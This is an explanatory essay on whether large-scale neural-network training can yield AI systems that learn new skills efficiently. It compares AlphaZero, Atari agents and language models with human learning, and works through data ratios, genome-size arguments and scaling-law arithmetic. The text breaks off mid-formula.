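# Can heavily trained AI systems become efficient learners?

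## What brute force means, and what it would mean to stop

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program acquires a skill from examples or practice instead of from rules that programmers write. Its leading systems today, including the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers find good values for those numbers by running the network over far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, and then by having it attempt tasks repeatedly. According to one hypothesis, this heavy training can itself produce a system that learns new things efficiently, so that developers need a large amount of resources once and only small amounts afterwards. The hypothesis is hard to judge until "heavy" and "efficiently" are defined. A learner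 can save on one resource by using much more of another, and learning one new skill with few resources doesn't show that the system as a whole is efficient.

### From random numbers to a working system

The network's adjustable numbers are called weights. They start out random, so the first outputs are noise. In each step of training, a computer feeds the network an input, measures how far the output falls from a target, and works out which small change to each weight would reduce that error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to match. This procedure is called gradient descent, and training consists mostly of repeating it, often hundreds of thousands of times or more.

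AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, is simple enough to show the parts. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes a board position and returns a probability *p* for each move and a forecast *v* of the game's result. Before each move the program runs 800 simulations of how play might continue, with the network as guide, and this search yields an improved set of move probabilities, *π*. The program plays both sides to the end and records the result *z* as −1, 0 or 1. Gradient descent then lowers the quantity

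(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

where the sum runs over the possible moves, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term falls as the forecast approaches the real result. The second falls as the network's own move preferences approach those that the search found. Nobody shows the program a good move; the rules score the finished game, and that score is the reward. Learning from rewarded attempts in this way is reinforcement learning.

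Language models begin with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a huge body of text. Every token supplies a correction, since the text contains the right answer. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a task such as writing a program, an automatic test checks the result, and gradient descent makes the successful attempts more likely. This provides much less feedback, because a pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on the longest chains of reasoning may yield less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Developers therefore need many attempts. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel puts the number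 at hundreds to thousands per task.

Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, but its context changes. The context is the text or other input that the model can take into account at one time. A model can get better at a task from examples in its context (in-context learning), but it loses that improvement when the context is gone.

### Data, computation, and trial and error

Brute force means reaching a result through very large amounts of data, computation or trial and error. Data are recorded examples from outside the system, such as human writing or human games. Computation is the arithmetic the machines carry out, and trial and error means making repeated attempts at the task itself.

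AlphaZero learned chess without data from human games, but it played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. Someone who played ten games a day for eighty years would need about 150 lifetimes to play as many. Generating the games took 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, and another 64 trained the network. Silver and colleagues point out that AlphaZero examined only 80 thousand positions a second in match play, against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, and lost none of 100 games. This shows how efficiently AlphaZero played once trained, but has no bearing on how efficiently it learned.

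BBF, an agent (a program that acts) for Atari video games, learns from much less play than AlphaZero did. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) limited it to 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. That is just under two hours of play per game, about the practice time of the professional tester whose scores serve as the human benchmark. BBF stores its play and trains on it repeatedly, making eight weight updates for every step, whereas DQN, the agent that began this line of work, made one update for every four steps. So much repetition tends to fit a network too closely to its earliest experience, so the training program periodically scrambles part of the weights and the network relearns from the stored play. The training takes about six hours on a single graphics processor (GPU).

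BBF scored above the human tester when averaged over the middle half of its runs. That average leaves out the worst quarter of the results, some of which are poor. On the game Alien, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports 1,092 points for BBF, 1,205 for the best newer variant and 7,128 for the human.

*Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) observes that methods for learning from limited data often need more computation. The amount varies considerably between methods. For the same two hours of the game Breakout, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports 17 GPU hours for one agent, 27 for another and 75 for a third.

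A system's experience is harder to count when it practises inside a simulation it has learned itself. EfficientZero, another Atari agent, also needs only two hours of real play, but Patel notes in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that it plays dozens of simulated games for each real step. For the owner of a robot that breaks when it falls, only the real attempts matter. In a reply to the post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the simulated ones also matter when comparing the system with people. If AlphaZero had needed only 100 games with an external simulator and could have imagined the other 39,999,900, Byrnes would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about it. The sensible course is always to count imagined attempts as computation.

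Some work also can't be repeated for training, whatever the budget. A thousand copies of a coding agent can work on identical copies of the same software project, but nobody can rerun a court case or an election a thousand times. In the same Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel concludes that learning such skills requires a system that can learn from scarce experience. If he is right, ending the reliance on brute force would save money and also let AI systems learn tasks that brute force can't teach them.

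### A fast learner inside a slow one

BBF learns efficiently because of how its designers built it. It starts each new game with fresh weights and needs another two hours of play, so nothing it learned in the last game helps with the next. Silver and colleagues likewise trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The hypothesis concerns efficiency that a system acquires through training.

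That calls for two processes, one inside the other. The outer loop is the slow, resource-intensive process that shapes a learner, which is training for a neural network and evolution for an animal. The inner loop is the fast learning the resulting system does on one new task. Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it gets better at learning further ones.

The idea is decades old. Schmidhuber (1987), in *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, proposed that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it, and he conceded that the machines available to him fell clearly short of what his scheme required. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, got a small version to work with a network that had 5,373 weights and an internal memory. In their hardest experiment,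 the tasks were quadratic functions of two variables, each with six random coefficients. At every step the network received a new pair of inputs and the correct answer for the previous pair, and had to predict the answer for the new pair. The outer loop, gradient descent, penalised every wrong prediction, including early ones, and so favoured weights that let the network learn a function quickly. It went through 128 functions, with up to 1,000 examples of each, 25,000 times, which makes as many as 3.2 billion presentations. Afterwards the network could approximate a new quadratic function from 35 examples, with the inner loop running entirely in its memory. A student who knows that a function is quadratic can solve for the six coefficients from six exact examples. The result is real but narrow, because Hochreiter and colleagues tested the network's fast learning only on functions from the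 family it had trained on.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) bears on whether engineers should design the inner loop themselves or leave the outer loop to find it. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation, namely search and learning, beat methods that build in human knowledge in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. His cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Nothing in his argument favours learning that wastes data or attempts, though the essay is easily misread as a defence of brute force. The words "brute force" appear in it as a complaint from chess researchers whose knowledge-based programs had lost out to massive search in 1997. Sutton wants designers to build in only the "meta-methods" by which a system finds structure for itself, and he asks for agents that "can discover like we can". An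 outer loop that finds a fast inner loop would fit his argument well, but his examples cannot settle whether large-scale training will find one, since they concern programs that became good at one task.

### What one more skill costs

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a stated level of skill. A measurement of it means little without the learner's starting point. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that the same kind of network looks extremely inefficient when it starts from random weights and very efficient when it starts from a strong base. The base supplies a prior, which is what the learner assumes about a task before it sees any data from it.

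For a system that already has such a base, the useful measure is how much extra data, experience and computation it needs to learn one more skill. This amount is not necessarily small. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that it is very large for current language models, because each added skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write out solutions and grading criteria, while an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. His argument concerns skills that developers add by further training. The same model may pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its context, so anyone reporting the amount has to specify whether the model learned through further training or from context.

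Whether the outer loop is worth its price is then a matter of arithmetic. Let it cost *C*. Let the finished system learn a new task for *c*, where learning the same task from scratch would cost *s*. After *n* tasks the trained system has used *C* + *nc*, and learning from scratch would have used *ns*. The two are equal when

*n* = *C* / (*s* − *c*)

In an invented example where *C* is 1,000,000 units, *s* is 1,000 and *c* is 10, the savings equal *C* after 1,000,000/990 tasks, or about 1,010. If *c* were 900, this would take 10,000 tasks, and if *c* were 1,000 or more, the savings would never reach *C*.

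The same invented numbers show how a system can use few resources on each additional task but an enormous amount in total, because *c* does not include *C*. If the outer loop took a thousand times more resources, the next task would still take 10 units, but break-even would lie beyond a million tasks. Improving the inner loop also helps little once *c* is small, since cutting *c* from 10 to 1 only moves break-even from about 1,010 tasks to 1,001. After that, only a smaller *C* or a larger *s* would lower the break-even point much.

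In this sum, *n* counts new tasks learned, so a session that merely uses an existing skill adds nothing to it. Patel observes that a developer can spread training costs over billions of sessions and so afford to be very wasteful. That seems right about revenue, but those sessions raise *n* only when the system learns a new task. If the system loses a skill whenever its context clears, *c* has to be counted again each time it relearns the skill, and with the invented numbers a hundred repetitions add up to as much as learning the task once from scratch. Data, computation, and trial and error each need a separate sum. A robot that does all its early training in simulation uses almost no real attempts in that training, so it may break even on real attempts with its first real task. The same training uses a lot of computation, so break-even in computation may lie many thousands of tasks away.

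### The adaptation, accumulation and replacement claims

The hypothesis comes in a weak, a middle and a strong form, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The adaptation claim is that a heavily trained system can reach a stated level on a task absent from its training with far less data, computation or trial and error than a comparable system without that training. New tasks on which performance starts low and climbs quickly with experience would support the claim. The climb is essential because a high score on the first attempt may only show that the system already had the skill. The claim would be weakened if performance stayed flat as experience grew, or if the advantage disappeared as tasks became less like those in training.

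The accumulation claim is that the system also keeps what it learns in use and builds on it, without retraining from scratch. Acquiring skills one after another in this way is called continual learning. The test is a long series of tasks, with the context cleared between them. The system should need fewer resources to learn the fiftieth related task than the first, and it should still have the early skills at the end. Patel reports that systems do little of this so far. His example on the Dwarkesh Podcast is Cursor Tab, a code-completion model that updates its weights from use, but learns a single objective from more than 400 million requests a day. He also gives the optimists' answer, that a context long enough to hold six months of work might make weight updates unnecessary. That would satisfy the claim only while the context lasted, and only if later tasks took fewer resources to learn.

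Engineers could write a program that gathers each day's experience and retrains a model's weights on it overnight. In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, the post's author says the continual learning would come from that program, not from the model's imitation training. Such a system might pass the test, but like BBF it would owe its efficiency largely to its designers.

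The replacement claim is that a heavily trained system can find a learning method that makes such heavy training unnecessary for later systems. Patel describes this as the AI companies' plan for jobs full of unfamiliar problems. They would first automate AI research, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. The decisive evidence would be a new network that started from random weights and used the method to reach comparable abilities with a small fraction of the data, computation and trial and error. It could not train on the older model's outputs, because it would then benefit from that model's heavy training. A method would fall short if it worked only on small networks, worked only from pretrained weights, saved data by using more computation, or merely halved the resources needed.

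Replacement does not require accumulation, because a model that forgets everything at the end of a session can still leave behind a written algorithm. Success would not reduce *C*, since the discovery would itself have depended on brute force. Only systems built afterwards could do without it.

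## People: fast learners produced by evolution

People already do much of what the hypothesis predicts for machines. An adult can learn a card game in an evening, still play it a year later and pick up a related game faster because of it, so people satisfy both the adaptation claim and the accumulation claim. People are also the product of evolution, an enormous search that *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) treats as an outer loop drawing on the lives of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. At least one outer loop on this scale has therefore produced an efficient learner. It is much less clear whether training a neural network resembles evolution closely enough to have the same result, and the answer depends on what people inherited from evolution.

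### How large the gap is

In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for about 105,000 hours by age 18, and at that rate would have taken in 210 million words. Patel treats each word as a token and rounds to 200 million. He estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference close to a million-fold.

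Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure and 100 trillion is 500,000 times, so the ratio reaches a million only at 200 trillion. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, or 75,000 times the human figure, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen 3, or 180,000 times. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well have used more. "A million fold" is possible for the largest training runs, but a hundred thousand fold is the safer figure for models whose developers have published their totals.

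Both ratios compare amounts of text without accounting for differences in skill. A frontier model finishes training with some command of law, medicine and dozens of languages, which no 18-year-old has. Part of the extra text went toward this breadth, so the ratios probably overstate the gap for any single skill, though it is hard to estimate by how much.

### The argument from evolution

Defenders of current AI systems often reply that the comparison leaves out most of the human side. Their argument runs as follows.

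1. Evolution was a long and costly outer loop that shaped the brain.
2. Each newborn inherits the result, both as a prior about the world and as machinery for learning.
3. A neural network starts from random weights, so its training has to do the work of evolution as well as that of childhood.
4. A fair comparison therefore sets pretraining against evolution and childhood together, and sets a person's practice at a new task against what the finished model needs for one.

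Animals provide good evidence that some abilities are inherited. Zador notes that a colt walks within hours of birth and that spiders hunt from the start. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. Supervised learning, which relies on labelled examples, couldn't explain skills that appear so early, or even the skills of a child. One system that Zador cites trained on 10 million pairs of questions and answers about images, and a child who asked a question every second would need 116 days without sleep to collect as many. He suggests, half seriously, that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name as "supervised learning" for training a network.

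Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a looser version of the argument to Patel in *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview. He accepts that the difference in data between models and people is a real puzzle, but guesses that it won't matter. He places pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and a person's on-the-spot learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He points out that a newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs, whereas a language model starts as a blank slate. This seems a reasonable way to think about training, but it doesn't predict how much data a model should need, since it is equally consistent with a model needing a thousand or a million times as much data as a person.

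Patel's best objection is that, after pretraining, developers still pay for large amounts of expert material for each new skill. If the trillions of tokens used in pretraining make up for the evolution that a network never had, the model should already have its prior and be able to learn further skills from little data. When Patel asked why companies build practice environments for particular programs such as Slack if models can already learn on the fly, Amodei answered that the aim is breadth. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model trained largely on fiction, generalised poorly. Its successor GPT-2 trained on a wide sample of the web, and could continue a list of house sizes and prices that it had never seen, though not very accurately. Amodei expects practice environments to improve generalisation in the same way once there are enough different ones.

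If he is right, training in each new environment should also improve skills that the environment doesn't target, and each new skill should require less expert material. Developers' spending is only indirect evidence, because they are paying for reliability in a commercial product and have little reason to find out how few examples would be enough. A more informative test would give a pretrained model and a working programmer the same manual for an unfamiliar language and the same exercises.

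### What fits in a genome

Patel also argues that the genome is too small for evolution to have pretrained the brain in the sense of storing finished weights. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he writes that the human genome takes up about 3 gigabytes, and only 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes.

His 3 gigabytes count a whole byte for each of the genome's 3 billion letters. As there are only four different letters, each carries 2 bits, and the total is nearer 0.75 gigabytes. Zador, who puts the ceiling at about 1 gigabyte, estimates what a full wiring diagram would take. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out the target of one connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so the whole diagram needs

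10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome's three billion letters hold 6 × 10⁹ bits, about 600,000 times too few to list every connection in the brain, even if the genome encoded nothing else. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and its genome is large enough to list every connection between them, but a mammal's genome is too small to do the same for its brain.

Although the literal version of the analogy fails, a genome can speed up learning without storing weights. A short rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size. Zador offers a more interesting rule of about the same length: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible. A very short prior, such as the knowledge that a function is quadratic, can also save a lot of data. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the genome as containing both innate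 priors and the mechanisms of lifelong learning.

Patel accepts something close to this. He thinks evolution found good hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as how far each step moves the weights) and good loss functions (the quantities that learning is meant to reduce), while the equivalent of weight training still takes place within each lifetime. He adds that the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, a guest on his podcast, argued that the loss functions mattered more. Hunger, pain and curiosity would be examples, since each determines what an animal learns from without specifying what it should do.

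Pretraining produces terabytes of weights, which include a great deal of knowledge about particular things. Evolution produced a genome of less than a gigabyte, and what fits into so little space is closer to a description of how to build a learner. In this respect, people are better evidence for the idea behind the replacement claim, that an extensive search can produce a compact method of learning, than for the idea that a large pretrained model is itself an efficient learner. They also don't show that gradient descent on text will find such a method, because evolution had to pass everything through the genome in every generation and pretraining doesn't have that restriction.

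Zador suspects that the restriction helped, because rules too short to record particular cases have to be general. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) cites several papers for the view that this compression is critical to flexible intelligence. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested part of the idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They used a small network with 1,973 adjustable numbers to generate a large one with 636,010 that recognises handwritten digits. The small network, which stands in for the genome, receives binary labels for two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly on digits, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connection strengths, rebuilt the large network from the small one's output, and repeated the cycle 500 times.

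A large network built in this way recognised 94% of new digits before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for one with random weights. With colour photographs, accuracy was 76% before training, compared with 89% after ordinary training. The genome for the photograph task was 92 times smaller than the network it generated, so a short description can evidently hold a lot of skill.

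Starting from a compressed genome did not make the photograph network learn faster. To the surprise of Shuvaev and colleagues, the network began at a higher score but then improved along the same curve as one that had started from random weights. Results on new tasks were mixed. The network generated for digits was somewhat slower than a random one at learning to recognise clothing. The network generated for photographs learned to read house numbers in one pass through the data instead of about 20, but so did a network that started with a direct copy of the full trained weights. The clearest gain came from a simulated running animal. When gravity rose by 50%, the version rebuilt from a compressed genome adapted much faster than a direct copy, because the copy had to unlearn odd tricks such as sliding along on its back. The outer loop also had help that natural evolution lacks, since weights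 learned in one "lifetime" fed back into the genome. The experiment makes it plausible that a genome can supply innate skill, but it leaves open how an outer loop comes to supply fast learning, which the hypothesis needs.

### A video game without its familiar cues

A person's prior also includes everything learned since birth. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people depend on this prior. They built a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. They redrew the game in several ways, keeping the goal and the shortest route the same. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online, told them nothing about the goal and gave them up to 30 minutes.

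| Version | Average minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Meanings swapped (enemies look like coins, ladders like fire) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
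| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues removed together | 20 | 40 | about 9 times the original |

Players did worse when they couldn't tell where the objects were than when they couldn't tell what the objects were. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did, so most had lost the clue to the game's goal. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random, and many told the experimenters they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the average covers only those who finished, the true slowdown is greater than the elevenfold figure in the table.

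For comparison, a reinforcement learning agent played a smaller game that it could manage. Forty people finished that game in about 3,000 actions, and another forty needed about 6,500 when the graphics no longer resembled anything familiar. The agent took about 4 million actions in both cases, averaged over the runs in which it succeeded. The human advantage was therefore roughly 1,300-fold with familiar graphics and still roughly 600-fold without them. As a rough extrapolation, twenty minutes on the hardest version at the same rate of play would take about 60,000 actions, roughly 65 times fewer than the agent used on an easier game.

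This remainder does not measure how much better the brain's algorithm is, for two reasons. Even the most confused players knew that things fall, that the left arrow key moves a character left and that a game has a goal. The agent was also an early one, and later agents such as BBF learn from far less play. Results on the small game give some support to Marblestone's emphasis on reward. A standard agent came nowhere near finishing it in 10 million steps, and the agent that succeeded did so because its designers had added a reward for curiosity.

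The experiment can't separate what people inherited through evolution from what they learned in childhood. Dubey and colleagues observe that the most useful assumptions appear earliest. Infants treat objects as connected wholes at about two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise individual objects quickly only at about a year and a half. An assumption that appears early could be innate, but a baby could also have learned it in its first weeks of sight. Knowing that keys open doors must come from experience. So people learn a new game quickly partly because of knowledge they have acquired, which is encouraging for the adaptation claim because training can supply acquired knowledge too.

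Such knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed that she was the goal and went straight to her, missing rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Counting what children see

The human figure of 200 million tokens covers only language. Patel estimates that sights and sounds would raise the total by adulthood to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens would have received 10,000 times as much data as a person if the human total is 10 billion, or 1,000 times as much if it is 100 billion.

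Counting in bits can reverse the result. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that each fibre of the optic nerve carries about 10 bits a second, and each human eye has about a million fibres. Allowing for the overlap between the two eyes, a child takes in roughly 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the 200 million waking seconds before the age of twelve. Forty trillion tokens of text, at 4 bits each, come to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has received 15 times as much data as the model.

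The two methods disagree so widely because most of what the eyes deliver is predictable. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) calls the raw bit rate meaningless for that reason, giving the example of someone sitting in a room and staring at a screen. According to the essay, attempts to measure the information in an image usually yield a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

People who lack a sense offer a partial test of whether the volume of data makes people intelligent. Steven Byrnes puts vision at more than 99% of the brain's sensory input, so if volume were the cause, blind people would be at an enormous disadvantage. Patel writes that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says that deaf and blind people are much worse at language tasks, but that their fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about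 unfamiliar problems, often remains normal. Neither essay cites a study for these claims, so the size of any difference is uncertain.

Even so, the observation is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on counting visual bits. It is weaker evidence against the value of sensory experience in general, because a blind child still hears, touches and moves, and can find out what happens to a cup that falls off a table. Hearing and touch may teach much the same facts about space and objects as sight does. Blind people also inherit the same genome as sighted people, so their abilities do not weaken the argument from evolution.

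### The teenage driver

Both sides' favourite example is learning to drive. Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Even if the preceding 16 years count as training data, he says, the total is 1,000 to 10,000 times less than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars. His estimate is roughly right for Tesla. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles with its supervised system, which at 30 miles an hour is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as many. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles amount to only about 70 times the teenager's waking hours, though the company also trains on billions of simulated miles.

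These figures don't show how much data the task requires. A fleet collects miles whether or not its developers need them, and the developers want a driver much safer than a teenager after 20 hours. The network also has to run on a computer inside the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, a small fraction of what a large language model uses in a data centre.

Byrnes proposes a version of the comparison that avoids most of these difficulties. Any known general learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving practice. A lack of earlier experience could then no longer explain a failure to learn. Byrnes is confident that the algorithm would not become a competent driver, since companies would otherwise have taken this route, which he thinks is far easier than the one they chose. His inference from what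 companies have done is less secure, because training a network of brain-like size this way might cost more than running a fleet, and the resulting system might not fit in a car.

### Whether people have a better learning algorithm

Mathematics and programming are a better test than driving because our ancestors didn't need them. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made this argument in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel. He considers it fundamental that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning they are worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. He grants that evolution may have given people an excellent prior for sight, hearing and movement. He recalls that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his time in his parents' house. But people also learn mathematics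 and programming quickly and reliably, although these hardly existed until recently. He concludes that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

Even if evolution did not select for mathematics, inherited priors may still help people learn it. A sense of quantity, of objects that persist and of causes that precede their effects could all help a student of algebra, whatever they evolved for. People also designed their notations and programming languages to suit human minds, so these subjects may be easy to learn partly because they were made that way. Sutskever's argument is strongest against the idea that people are born with specialised knowledge of everything they learn easily.

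Sutskever's one concrete suggestion is that people can judge how well they are doing before a task ends. A teenage driver can tell at once that a turn went badly, without waiting for an examiner. Reinforcement learning has a counterpart called a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. Current training of reasoning models, as Sutskever describes it, mostly scores only the finished attempt. He suspects that emotions partly serve as a value function in people, and mentions a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose a pair of socks. But he also told Patel that a value function only saves time, because training can achieve the same result more slowly without one. He believes that some deeper principle explains human generalisation but declined to describe it, so others cannot test it. He also acknowledges that neurons may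 do more computation than people assume, which would make them harder to match.

Byrnes thinks that the brain uses a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how its world works and plans with that knowledge, and that nobody has yet discovered the right version. He guesses that once someone does, one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. He bases this mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain performs, and only slightly on the data comparison.

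People who hold the opposing view agree that today's language models lack this kind of planning, but doubt that anything exotic is missing. They attribute most of the gap to unfair comparisons, either between educated people and randomly initialized networks or between whole brains and the small networks in cars. They think known techniques, such as learned simulations and repeated study of stored experience, could close the rest. Most of these techniques save data by using more computation, so the gaming card looks far too small. Size may also explain some of the gap, although Patel calculates that larger models alone could not close it.

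*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* gives two more reasons to doubt that the brain uses a special algorithm. First, the rules that neuroscientists have proposed for how brains adjust their connections perform no better than backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight contributed to an error. Second, the human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain, without any obvious new mechanism. Zador likewise sees no principle in the human brain that a mouse's lacks, and infers that the hard part of intelligence was already in place in the mouse. These similarities count only against an algorithm unique to humans, and Byrnes's algorithm could be old enough that mice have it too.

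A better learning algorithm would also be something that evolution found. Such an algorithm is compact enough for a genome to specify, so someone who credits evolution for human speed and someone who credits a better algorithm may be describing the same thing. They differ over whether developers can obtain it by training ordinary networks on more varied material or will have to discover it separately. A network with as many weights as the brain has connections, trained on a record of one childhood, would help settle this. If it learned new subjects about as quickly as a teenager, ordinary training methods would be good enough, though they might still require an enormous amount of computation. If it learned far more slowly, Sutskever and Byrnes would have a much stronger case.

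## Training on limited data with more computation

Nobody has trained a brain-sized network on one childhood's worth of language, but a scaling law can give an estimate of how it would do. A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one to the results of training more than 400 language models, which had 70 million to 16 billion weights and were each trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. If their law holds far outside the range of those experiments, extra size can replace only a modest amount of data. Researchers have saved more data by changing how they train models, though this has usually required more computation.

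### How much data size can replace

Performance here means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The formula is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, since text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few weights, and the third is the penalty for having too little data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the training runs from a published chart and found that Hoffmann's constants fitted them badly, because the paper had rounded them and the fitting program had stopped too early. The exponents *a* and *b* were 0.34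 and 0.28 in the original paper and are 0.3478 and 0.3658 in the new fit.

The two penalties add up, so extra weights can remove the first but never touch the second. To see how much data this saves, start from a compute-optimal model, meaning one with the lowest loss for the computation it used. Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. At the optimum, a model with 1% more weights and 1% less data must therefore have the same loss, which requires

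*a* × *A*/*N*ᵃ = *b* × *B*/*D*ᵇ

The penalty for size is then *b*/*a* times the penalty for data, and the two together come to (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*ᵇ. Now let *N* grow without bound. The penalty for size vanishes, and at the same loss the data penalty can grow to fill the whole amount. If *D*′ is the smaller quantity of data that this allows,

*B*/*D*′ᵇ = (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*ᵇ

and so

*D*/*D*′ = (1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*)

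With the original exponents, an infinitely large model needs about 8.5 times less data. With the refitted ones, it needs about 7.1 times less.

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel puts the factor at about 10 and concludes that people are on a different scaling curve from current models. The arithmetic supports his conclusion, since size alone would not close the gap. Llama 3.1 trained on 75,000 times as many tokens as a person takes in by 18, and cutting that by a factor of 8.5 would still leave a ratio of nearly 9,000. A model of realistic size would save less data. Patel assumes that a frontier model has 5 trillion weights and counts each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses as one weight, which makes the brain 20 times larger. By the original formula, a model with 20 times as many weights would need about 4.5 times less data, but training it would take more than four times as much computation.

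The data saving depends a good deal on the starting point, though. Developers often train models much smaller than the compute-optimal size because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions ratios of 2,000 tokens per weight, compared with the 20 that Hoffmann's team recommended. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 16 trillion tokens, the refitted formula implies that an infinitely large model could do as well with about 91 billion tokens, a saving of about 175-fold. Most of that saving comes from undoing the choice to train a small model, which used extra data to reduce running costs. The infinite model would still need more than 400 times the human figure.

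*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives size a larger role. It argues that an animal's lifespan limits how much it can experience, while evolution could add synapses as long as the animal ate more, so brains ended up with far more connections per unit of data than any sensible language model. Byrnes finds this explanation coherent but thinks it is wrong, partly because the cortex's circuits look nothing like a language model's layers. Under the formula, size can account for only a small part of the gap.

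### Where the formula stops being reliable

The infinite-size limit extrapolates the formula to very few tokens per weight, where it fits worst. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the runs' losses were far above those of other models trained with similar computation, by up to 70%. These five had the fewest tokens per weight in the data, under 0.4.

A likely reason is overfitting, in which a network matches its training text ever more closely while its predictions on new text get worse. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that the standard formula has no way to represent this, because at a fixed *D* the loss always falls as *N* grows. They propose

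*L* = *E* + (*L*₀ − *E*) × *h*/(1 + *h*), with *h* = *p*/*N*ᵅ + *q*/*T*ᵝ + *r* × *N*ᵞ/*D*ᵟ

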